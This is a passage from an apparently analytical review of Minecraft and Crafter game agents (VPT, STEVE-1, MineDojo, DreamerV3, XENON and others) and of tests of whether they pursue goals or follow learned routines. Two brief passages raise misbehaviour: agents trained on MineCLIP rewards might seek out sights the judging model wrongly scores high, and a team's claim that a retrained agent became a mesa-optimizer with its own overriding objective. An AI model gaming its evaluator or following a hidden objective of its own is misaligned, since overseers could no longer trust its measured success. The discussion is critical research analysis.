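An explicit estimate of the steps remaining represents progress toward a target better than a discount factor does. But Cai and colleagues trained their predictor on short tasks, where it can do well by recognising that a tree is near. A stricter test would train it on complete searches for diamonds, then compare its estimates in the same forest with and without an iron pickaxe in the inventory. The pickaxe should reduce the estimate by several thousand steps if the network has learned what the search requires. A network that relied on scenery would give similar estimates in both cases, because it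 would associate the trees with the start of an episode.

### Which measure bears on which claim

An action count is evidence of an agent's endurance, but not of its foresight. An agent that makes a diamond pickaxe has controlled the game for thousands of actions without a fatal mistake, which is impressive. The discount factor and the spacing of the rewards are better evidence of foresight, because they determine how far ahead training encourages an agent to look. They suggest that this is about a minute for VPT's reinforcement learning and less for DreamerV3's. The effective horizon helps test the claim that such tasks are too hard to learn without planning. Where it is short, a learner with very little lookahead can succeed, so success is weak evidence of planning.

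Removing the intermediate rewards would help separate these explanations. The cloned models would probably learn nothing without those rewards, but the finished VPT pickaxe agent makes a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes, which is often enough to learn from. An experimenter could continue training that agent with a reward only for the pickaxe, and raise the discount factor to 0.9999 so that a reward 10,000 steps away keeps 37% of its value. The agent seldom used coal or torches, so both should then become rarer. If the agent kept collecting wood and iron, their usefulness for making the pickaxe would be enough to sustain the chain of steps. If it gradually stopped, the chain had depended on the separate rewards.

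The experiment would need a control run with no rewards, because previously learned behavior and the KL penalty alone could preserve wood-chopping for some time. Another run with the original discount factor of 0.999 would show how much the discount matters. To test how much the action count matters, the experimenter could let the agent act five times a second instead of 20 and lower the discount factor to 0.996, which keeps the same weight on rewards a given number of seconds away. The task would then have a quarter as many actions but the same subgoals.

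Even if an agent trained on the final reward alone still completed the chain, it might be following a routine that training had selected because of its distant result.

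## Benchmarks of new targets: unseen items, instructions and creative tasks

Since 2022, researchers have built several Minecraft benchmarks that can give agents new targets, with tasks ranging from milking a cow to building a haunted house. What we can conclude from an agent's success depends on which part of the task was new to it.

### What can be new about a task

If an agent has learned to shear sheep when told "shear a sheep", a tester could give the same instruction in a snowy valley the agent has never visited. This new world tests whether the agent recognises sheep and can reach them. Asking for "some wool" instead is a new wording, which tests language. If the agent can also chop wood and craft, the tester could ask for a bed, which requires a new combination of known skills in a workable order. The tester could also ask for an item the agent has never pursued, such as string, which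 would require the agent to know or find out where string comes from.

A learned routine can still work in new worlds and with new wordings, because the steps stay the same. New combinations and new items test subgoal choice better, as long as the instruction doesn't list the steps. But it is hard to be sure an item is new to an agent. If the agent was trained on thousands of hours of online video, the videos probably show someone making the item, and a language model's training text probably includes the recipe.

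### MineDojo's tasks and its learned reward

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MINEDOJO*, published 3,141 Minecraft tasks, about a hundred times as many as earlier benchmarks had. Of these, 1,581 are programmatic, which means that a program can check whether the agent has succeeded. Each programmatic task has five parts:

T = (G, H, I, f_S, f_R)

G is the goal in English, H is a set of hints, and I is the starting situation, including the inventory, terrain and weather. The function f_S takes the game state and returns 1 for success and 0 otherwise. f_R is a hand-written reward for progress, which only a few tasks have. The tasks cover surviving for a number of days, harvesting materials, climbing the technology tree and fighting monsters. They include the MineRL task of obtaining one diamond.

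The 1,581 programmatic tasks come from templates, so many differ only in the terrain, the quantity or what the agent starts with. The set therefore has fewer than 1,581 distinct targets, but the variation makes it useful for the shortcut test, in which an agent starts with a tool it would normally have to make.

The other 1,560 tasks are creative. Each has a goal, hints and a starting situation, but no automatic check for success. The researchers wrote 216 of them, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and had GPT-3, an early large language model, suggest 302. Examples include racing on a pig and growing a cactus "up to the sky".

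Hand-writing a reward for each task would take too long, so Fan and colleagues trained MineCLIP, a network that scores how well a short video matches a piece of text. It learned from 640,000 pairs of video clips and the words that players spoke during them. In its usual form, the training loss for a batch of N pairs is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp s(Vᵢ, Gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(Vᵢ, Gⱼ)],

where s(V, G) is the similarity between the network's summaries of video V and text G. The loss is low when each clip matches its own text better than it matches the other texts in the batch. During reinforcement learning, MineCLIP scores the agent's latest 16 frames against the instruction, and the score serves as a reward.

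MineCLIP can reward only what the last few frames show. An agent told to shear a sheep would score well with a sheep in view, but it would score poorly while mining iron to make shears, because those frames would not match the instruction. Fan and colleagues suggest scoring the agent against each line of the task's hints in turn, which would reward it for reaching milestones described in text.

### Twelve tasks out of three thousand

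Fan and colleagues trained agents on only 12 tasks, or 0.4% of the set. Four involved cows and sheep, four were fights with monsters, and four were creative tasks: find a portal, find an ocean, dig a hole and lay carpet. None came from the technology tree, so these experiments did not test long crafting chains.

On the eight programmatic tasks, agents trained with MineCLIP rewards and a reward for completing the task succeeded in 37% of episodes on average, compared with 45% for agents trained with hand-written rewards. The researchers found no statistically significant difference, but eight tasks are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Results also varied greatly between training runs. The success rate for milking a cow was 64.5%, plus or minus 37.1 points across three runs.

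Without retraining the agents, the team then tested them in new worlds with different weather, light and terrain. Performance held up fairly well.

| Task | Training conditions | Unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 55.9% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 62.1% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 39.9% |

New targets were much harder. A single agent trained on all 12 tasks was tested on two instructions it had never received.

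| New target | No further training | After further training | Trained from scratch with the same practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a pig | 1.3% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Harvest spider string | 1.6% | 36.5% | 12.5% |

The agent failed at both tasks even though it had most of the skill they required. It hunted cows in 46.8% of episodes, and hunting a pig takes the same movements. It also beat spiders in 72.1% of episodes, and a spider often drops string when it dies. Fan and colleagues attribute the failures to the agent's lack of experience with pigs and string, but this pattern is what one would expect if training had tied each skill to a particular instruction. The improvement after further training shows that the skills could carry over, but only once new rewards had connected them to the new instructions.

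### Judging a creative task

A program cannot easily judge creative tasks, such as building a haunted house. The MineRL BASALT competition, which began in 2021, therefore used human judges for its four creative tasks, one of which was making a waterfall. Judges watched recordings of two agents and chose the one that had done the task better, and the organisers ranked the agents from these choices. Entrants had recordings of people doing the same four tasks, so BASALT mostly tested known targets in new worlds.

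Human judgement is expensive, so Fan and colleagues also used MineCLIP to judge episodes, counting an episode as a success if its score passed a threshold. To check this method, they had people collect 100 successful and 100 failed recordings of each of the four creative tasks. MineCLIP's F1 score, which penalises both false successes and missed ones, was between 97 and 100 out of 100.

These tasks are unusually easy to judge from a few frames. CLIP, an older image-and-text network with no Minecraft training, scored 98.4 at judging the ocean-finding task. Judging a two-storey house with a swimming pool would require looking around the whole building. MineCLIP was also the only source of reward for the creative tasks, so the agents were trained to score well on the same model that judged their success. If MineCLIP wrongly gave high scores to some sights, training would have led the agents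 to seek them out. The single agent's 99.1% success rate at finding a portal is therefore less reliable than its success rate at fighting spiders, which can be confirmed from the game itself.

MCU, a later benchmark, uses a model that takes in both images and text to grade recordings against written criteria. It also combines simple tasks into harder ones, so it tests new combinations of tasks as well as new worlds.

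Most of these methods check only the result, not whether the agent meant to produce it. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team addressed this in *SIMA 2* (2025), which describes an agent for many 3D games. In some of those games, the agent fails a task if it takes too many further actions after completing it. An agent that stops has probably recognised that it is done, because one that met the condition by accident would usually carry on.

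### Steering VPT with words

The VPT foundation model takes no instructions, but the VPT team also trained a version that received captions from narrated videos. Given a sentence, this version should do what players do while saying such things. According to Lifshitz and colleagues, who developed STEVE-1 to improve on it, it tended to continue its usual behaviour regardless of the text.

STEVE-1 represents a goal by what the screen looks like when someone achieves it. The researchers started with 54 million frames of recorded play by contractors and VPT models. They picked random moments in each recording, ran MineCLIP on the 16 frames leading up to each one, and labelled the preceding actions with the resulting embedding, z, as if it had been the player's goal all along. This method, called hindsight relabelling, doesn't require anyone to write instructions. The researchers then trained VPT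 further by behavioural cloning, with z as an extra input.

A second, smaller network turns written instructions into goals of this kind. It learned from 2,000 pairs of instructions and clips that people had put together, plus 8,000 generated instructions. Computation for the whole project cost about $60.

The trained policy still often ignored its goal, so the researchers amplified the goal's influence during play. At each step, the program computes the network's scores for every action twice, with and without the goal, and combines them:

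score = (1 + λ) f(o, z) − λ f(o).

If an action scores 2.0 with the goal and 1.5 without it, setting λ to 6 raises its score to 5.0. An action that scores 2.0 either way stays at 2.0. The formula therefore boosts actions that the goal makes more likely, but not those the agent would take out of habit. With λ at its best settings, between about 5 and 7, STEVE-1 collected 15 times as much wood as with λ at zero. The need for such a large correction suggests that the goal only weakly influenced the network, which was trained mainly by imitation.

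Lifshitz and colleagues compared STEVE-1 with the caption version and with a VPT model that received no instruction. Dividing the ratios from one comparison by those from the other gives a rough estimate of how much the captions helped.

| Measure | STEVE-1 relative to uninstructed VPT | STEVE-1 relative to caption version | Implied: caption version relative to uninstructed VPT |
|---|---|---|---|
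| Dirt | 75 times | 3.3 times | 23 times |
| Logs | 4.9 times | 4.4 times | 1.1 times |
| Seeds | 22 times | 8.1 times | 2.7 times |
| Distance travelled | 4.3 times | 2.2 times | 2.0 times |

The caption version had twice as much time per episode, so only its results for dirt, and perhaps seeds, are much better than the extra time would explain. The ratios for dirt are large partly because an uninstructed model collects so little of it.

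STEVE-1 did well on 11 tasks that take less than two and a half minutes, such as chopping a tree or swimming, although it confused digging with getting dirt, and swimming with going underwater. These tasks test whether it can follow new wordings in new worlds, but the behaviours they require were already common in VPT's training videos. The same network trained without VPT's pretraining could still collect dirt but could not find and chop trees.

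Rewording an instruction had a large effect on STEVE-1. It collected an average of 9.2 blocks when told to "get dirt" and 26.7 when given a longer instruction that repeated the request in five different ways. A person would treat the two as the same request. STEVE-1 seems to respond to how closely the words match certain images, and adding synonyms strengthens the match.

### From short instructions to crafting

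Lifshitz and colleagues also gave STEVE-1 two tasks that require gathering materials first: making planks, which takes logs, and building a tower, which takes blocks. Success rates were near zero when they gave it only the final goal. They then prompted it to collect the material first, logs or dirt, and switched to the final goal after a fixed time. With these chained prompts, STEVE-1 made planks 70% of the time and built a tower 50% of the time.

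The agent could chop trees and turn logs into planks, but it didn't tend to chop trees in order to get logs for planks, which is about the simplest subgoal in the game. The training method may partly explain this. Relabelling links a goal to the actions shortly before it is reached, and players normally already have logs shortly before they make planks. The network would then have few examples in which the right response to "planks" was to look for a tree.

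In one partial exception, STEVE-1 began to gather logs and build a small tower when given only the tower goal, after training on more than 60 million frames. This could be an early case of preparing for a goal, but Lifshitz and colleagues point out that their example clip showed a tower made of logs. The agent may have gone to trees because they looked like the goal. Starting the agent with plenty of logs would separate the two explanations. If it had been gathering logs as building material, it should build straight away, but if it had been responding to the look of wood, it might still go and chop.

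### Retraining VPT for survival

Retraining an agent with different rewards is another way to give it a new target. A small research team tried this with VPT models in three experiments, with mixed results.

In the first, the team took the VPT pickaxe agent and rewarded it for exploring and staying alive. It earned 2 points for each new patch of ground and 100 for each new type of terrain, and lost 300 for dying and 2 for each unit of damage. Agents that die restart in daylight, so they get little practice at night. To correct for this, the team started 70% of episodes after dark. The retrained agent travelled to new areas, avoided monsters and behaved differently at night. The team gave no success rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

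Survival was hardly a subgoal here, because the rewards penalised injury and death directly. The second experiment was a better test, because the team gave points only for collecting items, with more for rarer ones, to see whether the agent would learn to protect itself in order to collect more. The agent gathered items well but did not eat or build shelters, and it kept dying from hunger or at night.

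This failure counts against the idea that rewarding an agent for one goal will readily produce other behavior useful for that goal. But the agent had little opportunity to learn such behavior because, as the team notes, its starting policy had no skill at finding food or building shelters. Discounting would have made learning even harder. If the team kept VPT's discount factor, points the agent would lose by dying five minutes later counted for about 0.2% of their value.

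The third experiment aimed to produce an iron sword in five phases, each with rewards for different materials. The agent either kept to its old behaviour or wandered randomly. The team suggests that it had become a mesa-optimizer, a trained policy that itself searches for ways to achieve its own objective, and that this objective was overriding the new rewards.

A simpler explanation is that the agent had too little practice. The team describes each phase as 10,000 steps in ten simultaneous games. If that was all the training, the five phases came to half a million steps, about as many as the VPT pickaxe agent took in 40 of its 1.4 million episodes. STEVE-1 is also evidence against an internal objective that is hard to change. Lifshitz and colleagues tried several VPT models as starting points, and the best had already been trained with rewards for the diamond pickaxe. It learned, without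 apparent difficulty, to follow instructions to dig, explore or collect seeds. But they retrained it with labelled recordings, which give the network a correct action at every step. Rewards provide far less information, and that alone could account for the difference.

### Planners and controllers

Many current Minecraft systems combine two models to avoid the weakness that STEVE-1 showed with planks. A planner, usually a large language model, breaks the target into short tasks, and a controller such as STEVE-1 carries them out with the keyboard and mouse. The controller therefore does not need to have learned what wood is used for. Dreamer 4's list of prompts played the same role as the planner, but people wrote it in advance.

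In *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's language model GPT-4o chooses subgoals, each consisting of an action, an item and a number, such as (CRAFT, iron_pickaxe, 1). STEVE-1 handles movement and gathering, a separate program handles crafting, and a checker moves on to the next subgoal only when the inventory contains the right items. The system completed 76% of 53 tasks. The paper compares this with a published average of 59% for Optimus-1, an earlier system that also used a language-model planner.

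| Kind of item | Tasks | StructAgent | Optimus-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 12 | 100% | 99% |
| Stone | 10 | 70% | 92% |
| Iron | 17 | 65% | 47% |
| Golden | 7 | 86% | 9% |
| Redstone | 7 | 57% | 25% |

The StructAgent percentages are consistent with one attempt per task, so luck could have affected them a lot. The system did better on golden items than on stone ones, for instance, even though golden items take more steps. Its tests stopped at redstone and did not include diamonds.

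A more informative comparison varied when GPT-4o used recipes to plan. Wu and colleagues had built a table of 613 items and their ingredients from the game's own recipe data. In one version of the system, GPT-4o consulted this table only if it found no similar past success in its memory. The memory held successes with stone items but none with iron, so GPT-4o copied plans for stone items and stopped too early. One plan for an iron item ended with a wooden axe. This version completed none of the 17 iron tasks. When GPT-4o always received the recipe table as well, the system completed 11.

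The controller was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the plan. The program got the correct order of steps from the recipe table, and it also deletes any early steps that the inventory already satisfies. Such a system would therefore pass the shortcut test, but passing would be evidence about the recipe table and the deletion rule, not about STEVE-1.

A planner with no recipe for an item might still work one out by analogy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Experience Transfer for Multimodal LLM Agents in Minecraft Game* with a system called Echo. It stores each success with a description of the materials, steps and uses, then retrieves similar cases when proposing something new. After making a wooden pickaxe, for example, it identified planks and stone as materials for tools and proposed a stone pickaxe with stone in place of the planks. The plan worked when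 Echo tried it in the game, so Echo kept it.

Li and colleagues report that Echo obtained new items 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast as earlier systems, often getting several similar items in quick succession. Such bursts would be expected if solving one recipe helped with similar ones. Removing the description of steps reduced success on crafting chains by 12%, the largest drop for those tasks. After 30 episodes of a longer test, however, Echo's success rate was 45%, only slightly above the 43% for MP5, an earlier system. Li and colleagues also write that Echo fell short of the best rival on a group of tasks that required substituting one item for another, but it scored slightly higher in their published results.

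The items Echo proposes are new in the sense that its own memory doesn't contain them. But its planner is a language model that was very likely trained on text about stone pickaxes, so the analogy may only have helped it retrieve a recipe it had already learned. Testing the analogy properly would require recipes that appear nowhere on the internet.

### Playing Minecraft after training on other games

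The SIMA Team excluded Minecraft from the games it used to train its agent, SIMA 2. The agent is a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, that the team trained further on recordings from other games and then by reinforcement learning. It takes in the screen image and an instruction and produces keyboard and mouse actions, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. For the Minecraft test, the team chose 50 MineDojo tasks in combat, harvesting and the technology tree, with 15 starting situations for each.

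SIMA 2's game training did not cover Minecraft's controls, menus or rules, so this is a harder test than a new world or a new wording. But Gemini was trained on a great deal of writing about Minecraft. The team acknowledges this and presents the test as a measure of how much this knowledge helps an agent act in the game. The human comparison group played video games but had never played Minecraft, and received written instructions on the controls and main rules.

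*SIMA 2* claims robust generalization to unseen environments. In the games it had trained on, the agent succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly as often as people. The gap with people was wider in resource gathering and combat, which are two of the three kinds of task in the Minecraft set.

*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed group, reports about twice the previous best success rate on Minecraft tasks for an agent trained on more than 20,000 hours of play and other computer use. One summary of the results groups Minecraft with unseen environments, but the experiments test it separately from unseen games. The agent had therefore probably trained on Minecraft, in which case the result shows greater skill at the game, not transfer to an unfamiliar one.

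In recordings of play, more than 90% of actions repeat the previous one, so these easy predictions dominate ordinary cloning. *Game-TARS* halves the weight of each successive repeat, so the k-th identical action in a row counts for (1/2)ᵏ⁻¹. The 60 attack actions needed for a log then count for slightly less than two actions in total, while the first action after the player turns from the tree to the crafting menu counts for a full one. The researchers also paid players to say what they were thinking at least three times a minute as they played, and trained the agent to write similar thoughts at important moments. If VPT crafted so little because moments of choice were rare in its data, these changes should help.

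### Where success on a new target comes from

Success on short tasks comes mostly from overlap with earlier training, since it drops sharply without that overlap, even when the new target is as close to a familiar one as a pig is to a cow. On longer tasks, the plan matters most. With correct plans, StructAgent went from completing none of its 17 iron tasks to completing 11. STEVE-1 almost never made planks until it was given two prompts in the right order, which raised its success rate to 70%. In both cases, the controller already had the skills, and something outside it supplied the order.

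The controller therefore accounts for a smaller but real share of the difficulty. An iron task takes about 11 subgoals, so if they were equally difficult, StructAgent would need to complete each one about 96% of the time to finish 65% of the tasks. Much of the remaining trouble also came from the controls. The crafting program sometimes clicked just outside the right slot, and STEVE-1, whose memory covers about six seconds, sometimes wandered away from a crafting table the system still needed.

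This division is harder to apply to SIMA 2, in which one network both writes the reasoning and chooses the actions. If such an agent were told to make a bed, it might write that it needs wool and then look for sheep. The written plan could be guiding its actions, or the network could have chosen to look for sheep without it. An experimenter could test this by deleting the reasoning, or replacing it with a plausible plan for a different item, and watching where the agent goes.

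## Changed worlds: recipes, biomes, appearances and rules

MineDojo and later benchmarks give agents new goals without changing the rules of the game. An experimenter can also change the game while keeping the goal the same.

### What random worlds keep constant

Minecraft's randomly generated worlds give agents a great deal of variety in training, but only some features of the game vary.

| Feature | Does it vary in ordinary training? | What changing it tests |
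|---|---|---|
| Terrain, biome (forest, desert and so on) and starting place | In every episode | Finding familiar things in new places |
| Numbers of trees, animals and enemies | Within limits | Coping with scarcity and danger |
| Appearance of blocks and animals | Hardly at all | Recognition |
| Recipes | Never | Replacing a step that no longer works |
| Tool needed to mine each block | Never | Putting the steps in a new order |
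| Behaviour of blocks, such as sand falling | Never | Revising expectations |

MineDojo's agents mostly kept their skills when Fan and colleagues changed the terrain, weather and light. Such tests give no information about the last three rows of the table, however many worlds they include. Training uses a new random layout for every episode but always the ordinary rules. Under those rules, a policy that checks the rules as it plays and chooses its steps accordingly can take the same actions in every layout, and earn the same rewards, as a policy that follows the ordinary recipes by habit.

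Some researchers now vary the rules during training as well. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) describes a method in which a language model writes training levels as code, which could change how combat works or what a player must do to reach the next dungeon floor. Agents trained this way for Craftax, a survival game with a long chain of achievements, scored 17% higher on average than agents trained with the best alternative method. But they were tested in the ordinary game, so the result doesn't show whether they could handle rules they had never encountered.

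### A pickaxe that takes four planks

A wooden pickaxe normally takes three planks and two sticks. On the crafting table's three-by-three grid, the planks fill the top row and the sticks go below the middle plank. Suppose an experimenter changes the recipe to require a fourth plank in one of the four empty squares.

| Kind of agent | What it could notice | What it would have to change |
|---|---|---|
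| Native interface | The usual arrangement produces no pickaxe | Add a plank in the right square |
| Single "craft" command | The command does nothing with only three planks | Keep at least four planks |
| Language-model planner | The crafting step fails | The number of planks in its plan |

The change is hardest for the agent that drags ingredients with a mouse, because it would have to interrupt a practised sequence and find the right square by trial and error. An agent that uses Minecraft's recipe book could make the new pickaxe without noticing any difference, because the book places the right ingredients for it, so a tester would need to switch the book off.

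An agent with a craft command could also pass by accident. If it converts three logs into twelve planks, it has six left after making the table and sticks, while an ordinary pickaxe needs only three. The command then works as before, so the agent's success is no evidence that it adapted.

Requiring seven planks would be a better test. Seven planks and two sticks exactly fill the crafting grid, and the total rises to thirteen planks, so the agent needs a fourth log. It would have to gather more wood because of a recipe it will use later at the crafting table.

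How hard a changed recipe is for a planner depends on where it gets its recipes. If StructAgent's recipe table were rebuilt after the change, GPT-4o would receive the new number without having to discover it. A planner that relied on recipes from its training data would plan for three planks. When the step failed, it would have to work out whether the recipe or the controller was the cause.

### Dreamer 4 in unfamiliar dimensions

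The papers that introduced VPT, STEVE-1, DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 don't test a trained agent in Minecraft with a changed recipe or tool requirement. This is a serious gap, because such a test would give direct evidence about whether these agents choose their steps in order to reach a target.

The nearest experiment on these systems in Minecraft concerns Dreamer 4's world model. Besides the Overworld, where players start, the game has two other dimensions. The Nether is an underworld of lava and red blocks, and the End has yellow blocks and black towers. Hafner and colleagues trained a world model on video from all three dimensions but gave it the players' actions only for the Overworld. They then showed it 320 frames from the Nether or the End and had it predict the next 16 (0.8 seconds) from the player's actions. They placed its accuracy q on a scale between two other models:

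relative accuracy = (q − q_none) / (q_all − q_none),

where q_none is the accuracy of a model trained without any actions and q_all that of a model trained with all of them. The result was 76% on a measure that compares individual pixels and 80% on one that compares visual structure.

So the model learned what the controls do from the Overworld, and it could apply this to scenery for which it had no recorded actions. It still needed training video of that scenery. In an earlier experiment, a model trained only on Overworld video made poor predictions in the Nether.

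This is an impressive result about prediction, but most of what the model had to predict follows the same rules in every dimension. For example, moving the mouse left turns the view left in the Nether too. The test also involved no goal, and predicting that a pickaxe will break a block is equally useful to an agent looking for diamonds and to one building a house. The experiment did not test the policy that chooses Dreamer 4's actions, which is a separate output of the network.

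Even if the world model learned a new recipe, the policy would keep using the old one until it had trained on the corrected predictions.

### Changed appearances and numbers in Crafter

More controlled tests exist for Crafter, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent sees 7 by 9 squares of a 64 by 64 world and chooses among 17 actions. The game has 22 achievements, including collecting wood, making an iron pickaxe and collecting a diamond, which is the hardest. An agent can train in a few hours on one GPU, so researchers can run comparisons that would take a great deal of compute in Minecraft.

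Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, made four differently coloured versions of common objects such as trees, stones, cows and zombies. They trained agents for one million steps in worlds where the first version was the most common, then tested them in worlds that contained only the other three. They used Crafter's standard score:

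S = exp[(1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1,

where sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. This gives rare achievements a lot of weight. Raising the rate for diamonds from 0% to 1% adds as much as raising the rate for wood from 49% to 99%.

The table gives average scores over ten training runs for a standard agent and for one that divides the image into patches and learns which to attend to.

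| Share of each test colour during training | Standard agent, training colours | Standard agent, test colours | Patch-based agent, training colours | Patch-based agent, test colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 9.9 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| 4% | 10.1 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| 1% | 10.5 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 0% | 10.5 | 7.3 | 11.1 | 8.0 |

A modest amount of variety in training prevented any drop in score. Agents trained without it kept some of their score, which Stanić and colleagues attribute to chance and to things that had not changed colour, such as water and iron. These results mainly concern recognition, since an agent that doesn't recognise a recoloured tree will leave it standing whether or not it is trying to get wood.

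The team also changed how many objects the world contained. Agents trained with about 764 trees and 3 zombies, then faced a world with 52 trees and 60 zombies. The standard agent's score fell from 14.6 to 3.0 and the patch-based agent's from 17.8 to 4.9. But the second world is much harder for any player, and without a score for agents trained there, we can't tell how much of the drop came from a failure to adapt.

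Another of their experiments shows that an agent can follow a long chain without remembering any of it. A version with no memory, which responded only to the current image, unlocked 21 of the 22 achievements after 20 million steps. Stanić and colleagues suspected that it used the picture of its inventory as a "scratchpad". When they removed the inventory from the image and retrained the standard agent, its score fell from 10.3 to 6.9. An agent that works this way can respond to what it is carrying, but the picture doesn't show what the items can be used for, which is what a new recipe changes.

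### Changed rules in Crafter

*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) changed Crafter's terrain (so that lava might be harmless), its survival rules (so that cows might attack) and its "task dependencies", which are the items each material yields, the tool needed to mine it, and the materials needed for a table or furnace. In the world where only the dependencies changed, players got wood from grass, could get diamonds by hand and needed two diamonds for a table. A program checked that every achievement was still possible. The ingredients of tools stayed the same, so none of the worlds had anything like a four-plank pickaxe.

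One DreamerV3 agent trained in ordinary Crafter for one million steps and was then tested in the altered worlds. A separate agent trained in each altered world for the same number of steps. Agents earned one point for each achievement and 0.1 for each unit of health they gained, and lost 0.1 for each unit of health they lost.

| What changed | Trained in ordinary Crafter | Trained in the altered world |
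|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| Survival rules | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Task dependencies | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| All three | 1.2 | 5.1 |

The right-hand column lets us separate difficulty from failure to adapt. With changed dependencies, the agent trained in ordinary Crafter lost 8.5 points. An agent trained under the new rules scored 2.7 points less than in ordinary Crafter, so about that much of the loss probably reflects a harder world. The other 5.8 points come from training under different rules. Each figure is an average of 20 episodes, apparently from a single trained copy, so the small differences in the table may not mean much, but a gap of 5.8 points is too large to be luck in the test episodes.

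Skilled Crafter players adapted far better, earning between 16 and 18 points after five episodes in the altered worlds. However, people can revise their beliefs over those episodes, while a trained copy of DreamerV3 can adapt only through its memory of the current episode. Because the rules never changed during training, DreamerV3 was never rewarded for using that memory to keep track of them.

### Systems that rewrite an explicit plan

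Researchers have built other platforms, such as Polycraft (a modified version of Minecraft) and NovelGridworlds (a simpler game on a grid), to introduce unexpected changes after an agent has learned a task. Systems that store their knowledge of the game in a readable form have an advantage in these tests because they can replace one fact without changing the rest.

*ADAM* (2024) describes a Minecraft agent that uses its own experience to build a causal graph of which items each item depends on. The paper also considers a modified technology tree, for which knowledge from the internet is wrong. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) gives a language-model agent a world model that checks whether each action fits the rules of the game, and tests the agent in the Mars environment.

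Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, report a detailed experiment with an agent called XENON. Its language model makes a first guess at the ingredients of each item, and an ordinary program then corrects the guesses. After each attempt, the program learns only whether it succeeded. It proceeds as follows:

1. For each item, it counts the successes and failures of mining, crafting and smelting. It rules out an action that has at least two more failures than successes.
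2. If it has ruled out all three actions, it concludes that the list of ingredients is wrong. It borrows the ingredients of items with similar names that it has already obtained, asking for two of each at the first revision, four at the second and six at the third.
3. If that fails too, it asks for eight of every material it has used in crafting so far.
4. When it obtains the item, it records what the game actually used up.

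With the four-plank pickaxe, XENON would fail six times with three planks and six more times with two. It would then try four and succeed, as long as it had picked planks and sticks as the ingredients based on a similar item, such as a wooden sword. This trial and error is slow, but it produces the right recipe in a form that every later plan can use.

To test XENON under changed rules, Lee and colleagues used a text version of Minecraft in which every valid step succeeds. They altered the ingredients of some items, the actions needed to get them, or both. The system's starting knowledge was enough to obtain 16 of 67 target items before any changes and nine after the largest changes. The table gives the share of the 67 items whose ingredients each version of the system had exactly right after 3,000 steps.

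| Ingredients corrected by | Actions corrected by | Ordinary rules | Changed ingredients | Changed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON's program | XENON's program | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| XENON's program | Language model | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Language model | XENON's program | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Nothing | XENON's program | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

The language model was poor at correcting itself when the new rules contradicted what it had learned in training. Lee and colleagues also adapted ADAM's method, which assumes that a new item needs every material the agent has used before and has the agent gather plenty of each. This strategy failed when the actions changed, because the agent could no longer get the materials.

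XENON's designers wrote the goal pursuit into the program, which starts from the target item and works backwards through the graph to find which items are missing. The experiment shows that such a program can correct its stored knowledge from very little feedback, but not that a trained network can pursue a goal flexibly. It also didn't test STEVE-1 under changed rules. Lee and colleagues used STEVE-1 as the controller in Minecraft itself, but only under the ordinary rules, where XENON's accuracy was about 0.6.

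### A missing goal or a false belief

An agent that fails after a rule change may have no goal, or it may have a goal and a false belief about how to reach it. Suppose an agent chooses the plan that makes a diamond most likely according to its beliefs b:

plan = argmax over p of Σ b(R) P(diamond | p, R),

where the sum runs over the possible sets of rules R. If b puts nearly all its weight on the ordinary rules, the agent will collect wood for a pickaxe even in a world where it could dig up diamonds by hand. An agent with a fixed routine would do the same.

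An experimenter can give a language model false rules directly, by writing them into its instructions. Tang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent averaged 5.0 points in the world with changed dependencies, but only 1.8 when they gave it the rules of ordinary Crafter, which were false there. The achievements to unlock were the same, so the false rules were probably enough to cause the drop.

In a world with changed survival rules and dependencies, giving the agent the correct rules raised its average from 1.5 to 4.9, still well below the 7.7 it earned in ordinary Crafter without being given any rules. Part of this gap may exist because the changed world is harder, but part seems to come from the agent not using the information. In one episode of a related GPT-4 system, the model wrote that a table requires diamonds, then produced a plan that began with gathering more wood.

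An agent's false belief can also keep it from trying the action that would correct the belief. Tang and colleagues describe a world in which digging up a diamond by hand yields coal. Their system seldom discovered this, because it didn't try to mine diamonds without an iron pickaxe.

A tester can measure how long a VPT model or DreamerV3 takes to learn a new recipe, although the recipe can't be written into the agent's instructions. If an agent trained under the old rules needs N_old steps to master the recipe and a fresh agent needs N_fresh, the fraction of training steps saved is 1 − N_old/N_fresh. Tang and colleagues' results supply only part of this comparison, because they did not continue training the Crafter agent in the altered worlds. Any reduction in steps would also be hard to interpret, because the experienced agent can already walk and chop. The tester would need a third agent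 trained for just as long on an unrelated target, such as hunting.

Even then, faster learning could come from useful habits. A more direct test would teach the agent the changed recipe first and then check whether it gathers the right materials, so that ignorance of the recipe couldn't explain a failure. The tester could take a trained DreamerV3 agent, change the wooden pickaxe recipe to require seven planks, and let the agent practise only at a crafting table with plenty of wood in its inventory. Once it made the pickaxe reliably, the tester would stop all training and start it in a new forest with nothing. If the agent collected a fourth log before going to the table, it would be preparing for the recipe it had just learned. If it collected three and got stuck, its chopping would not depend on what it had learned about the pickaxe. A control group that practised at the table with the ordinary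 recipe would show whether the break from chopping had damaged that skill.

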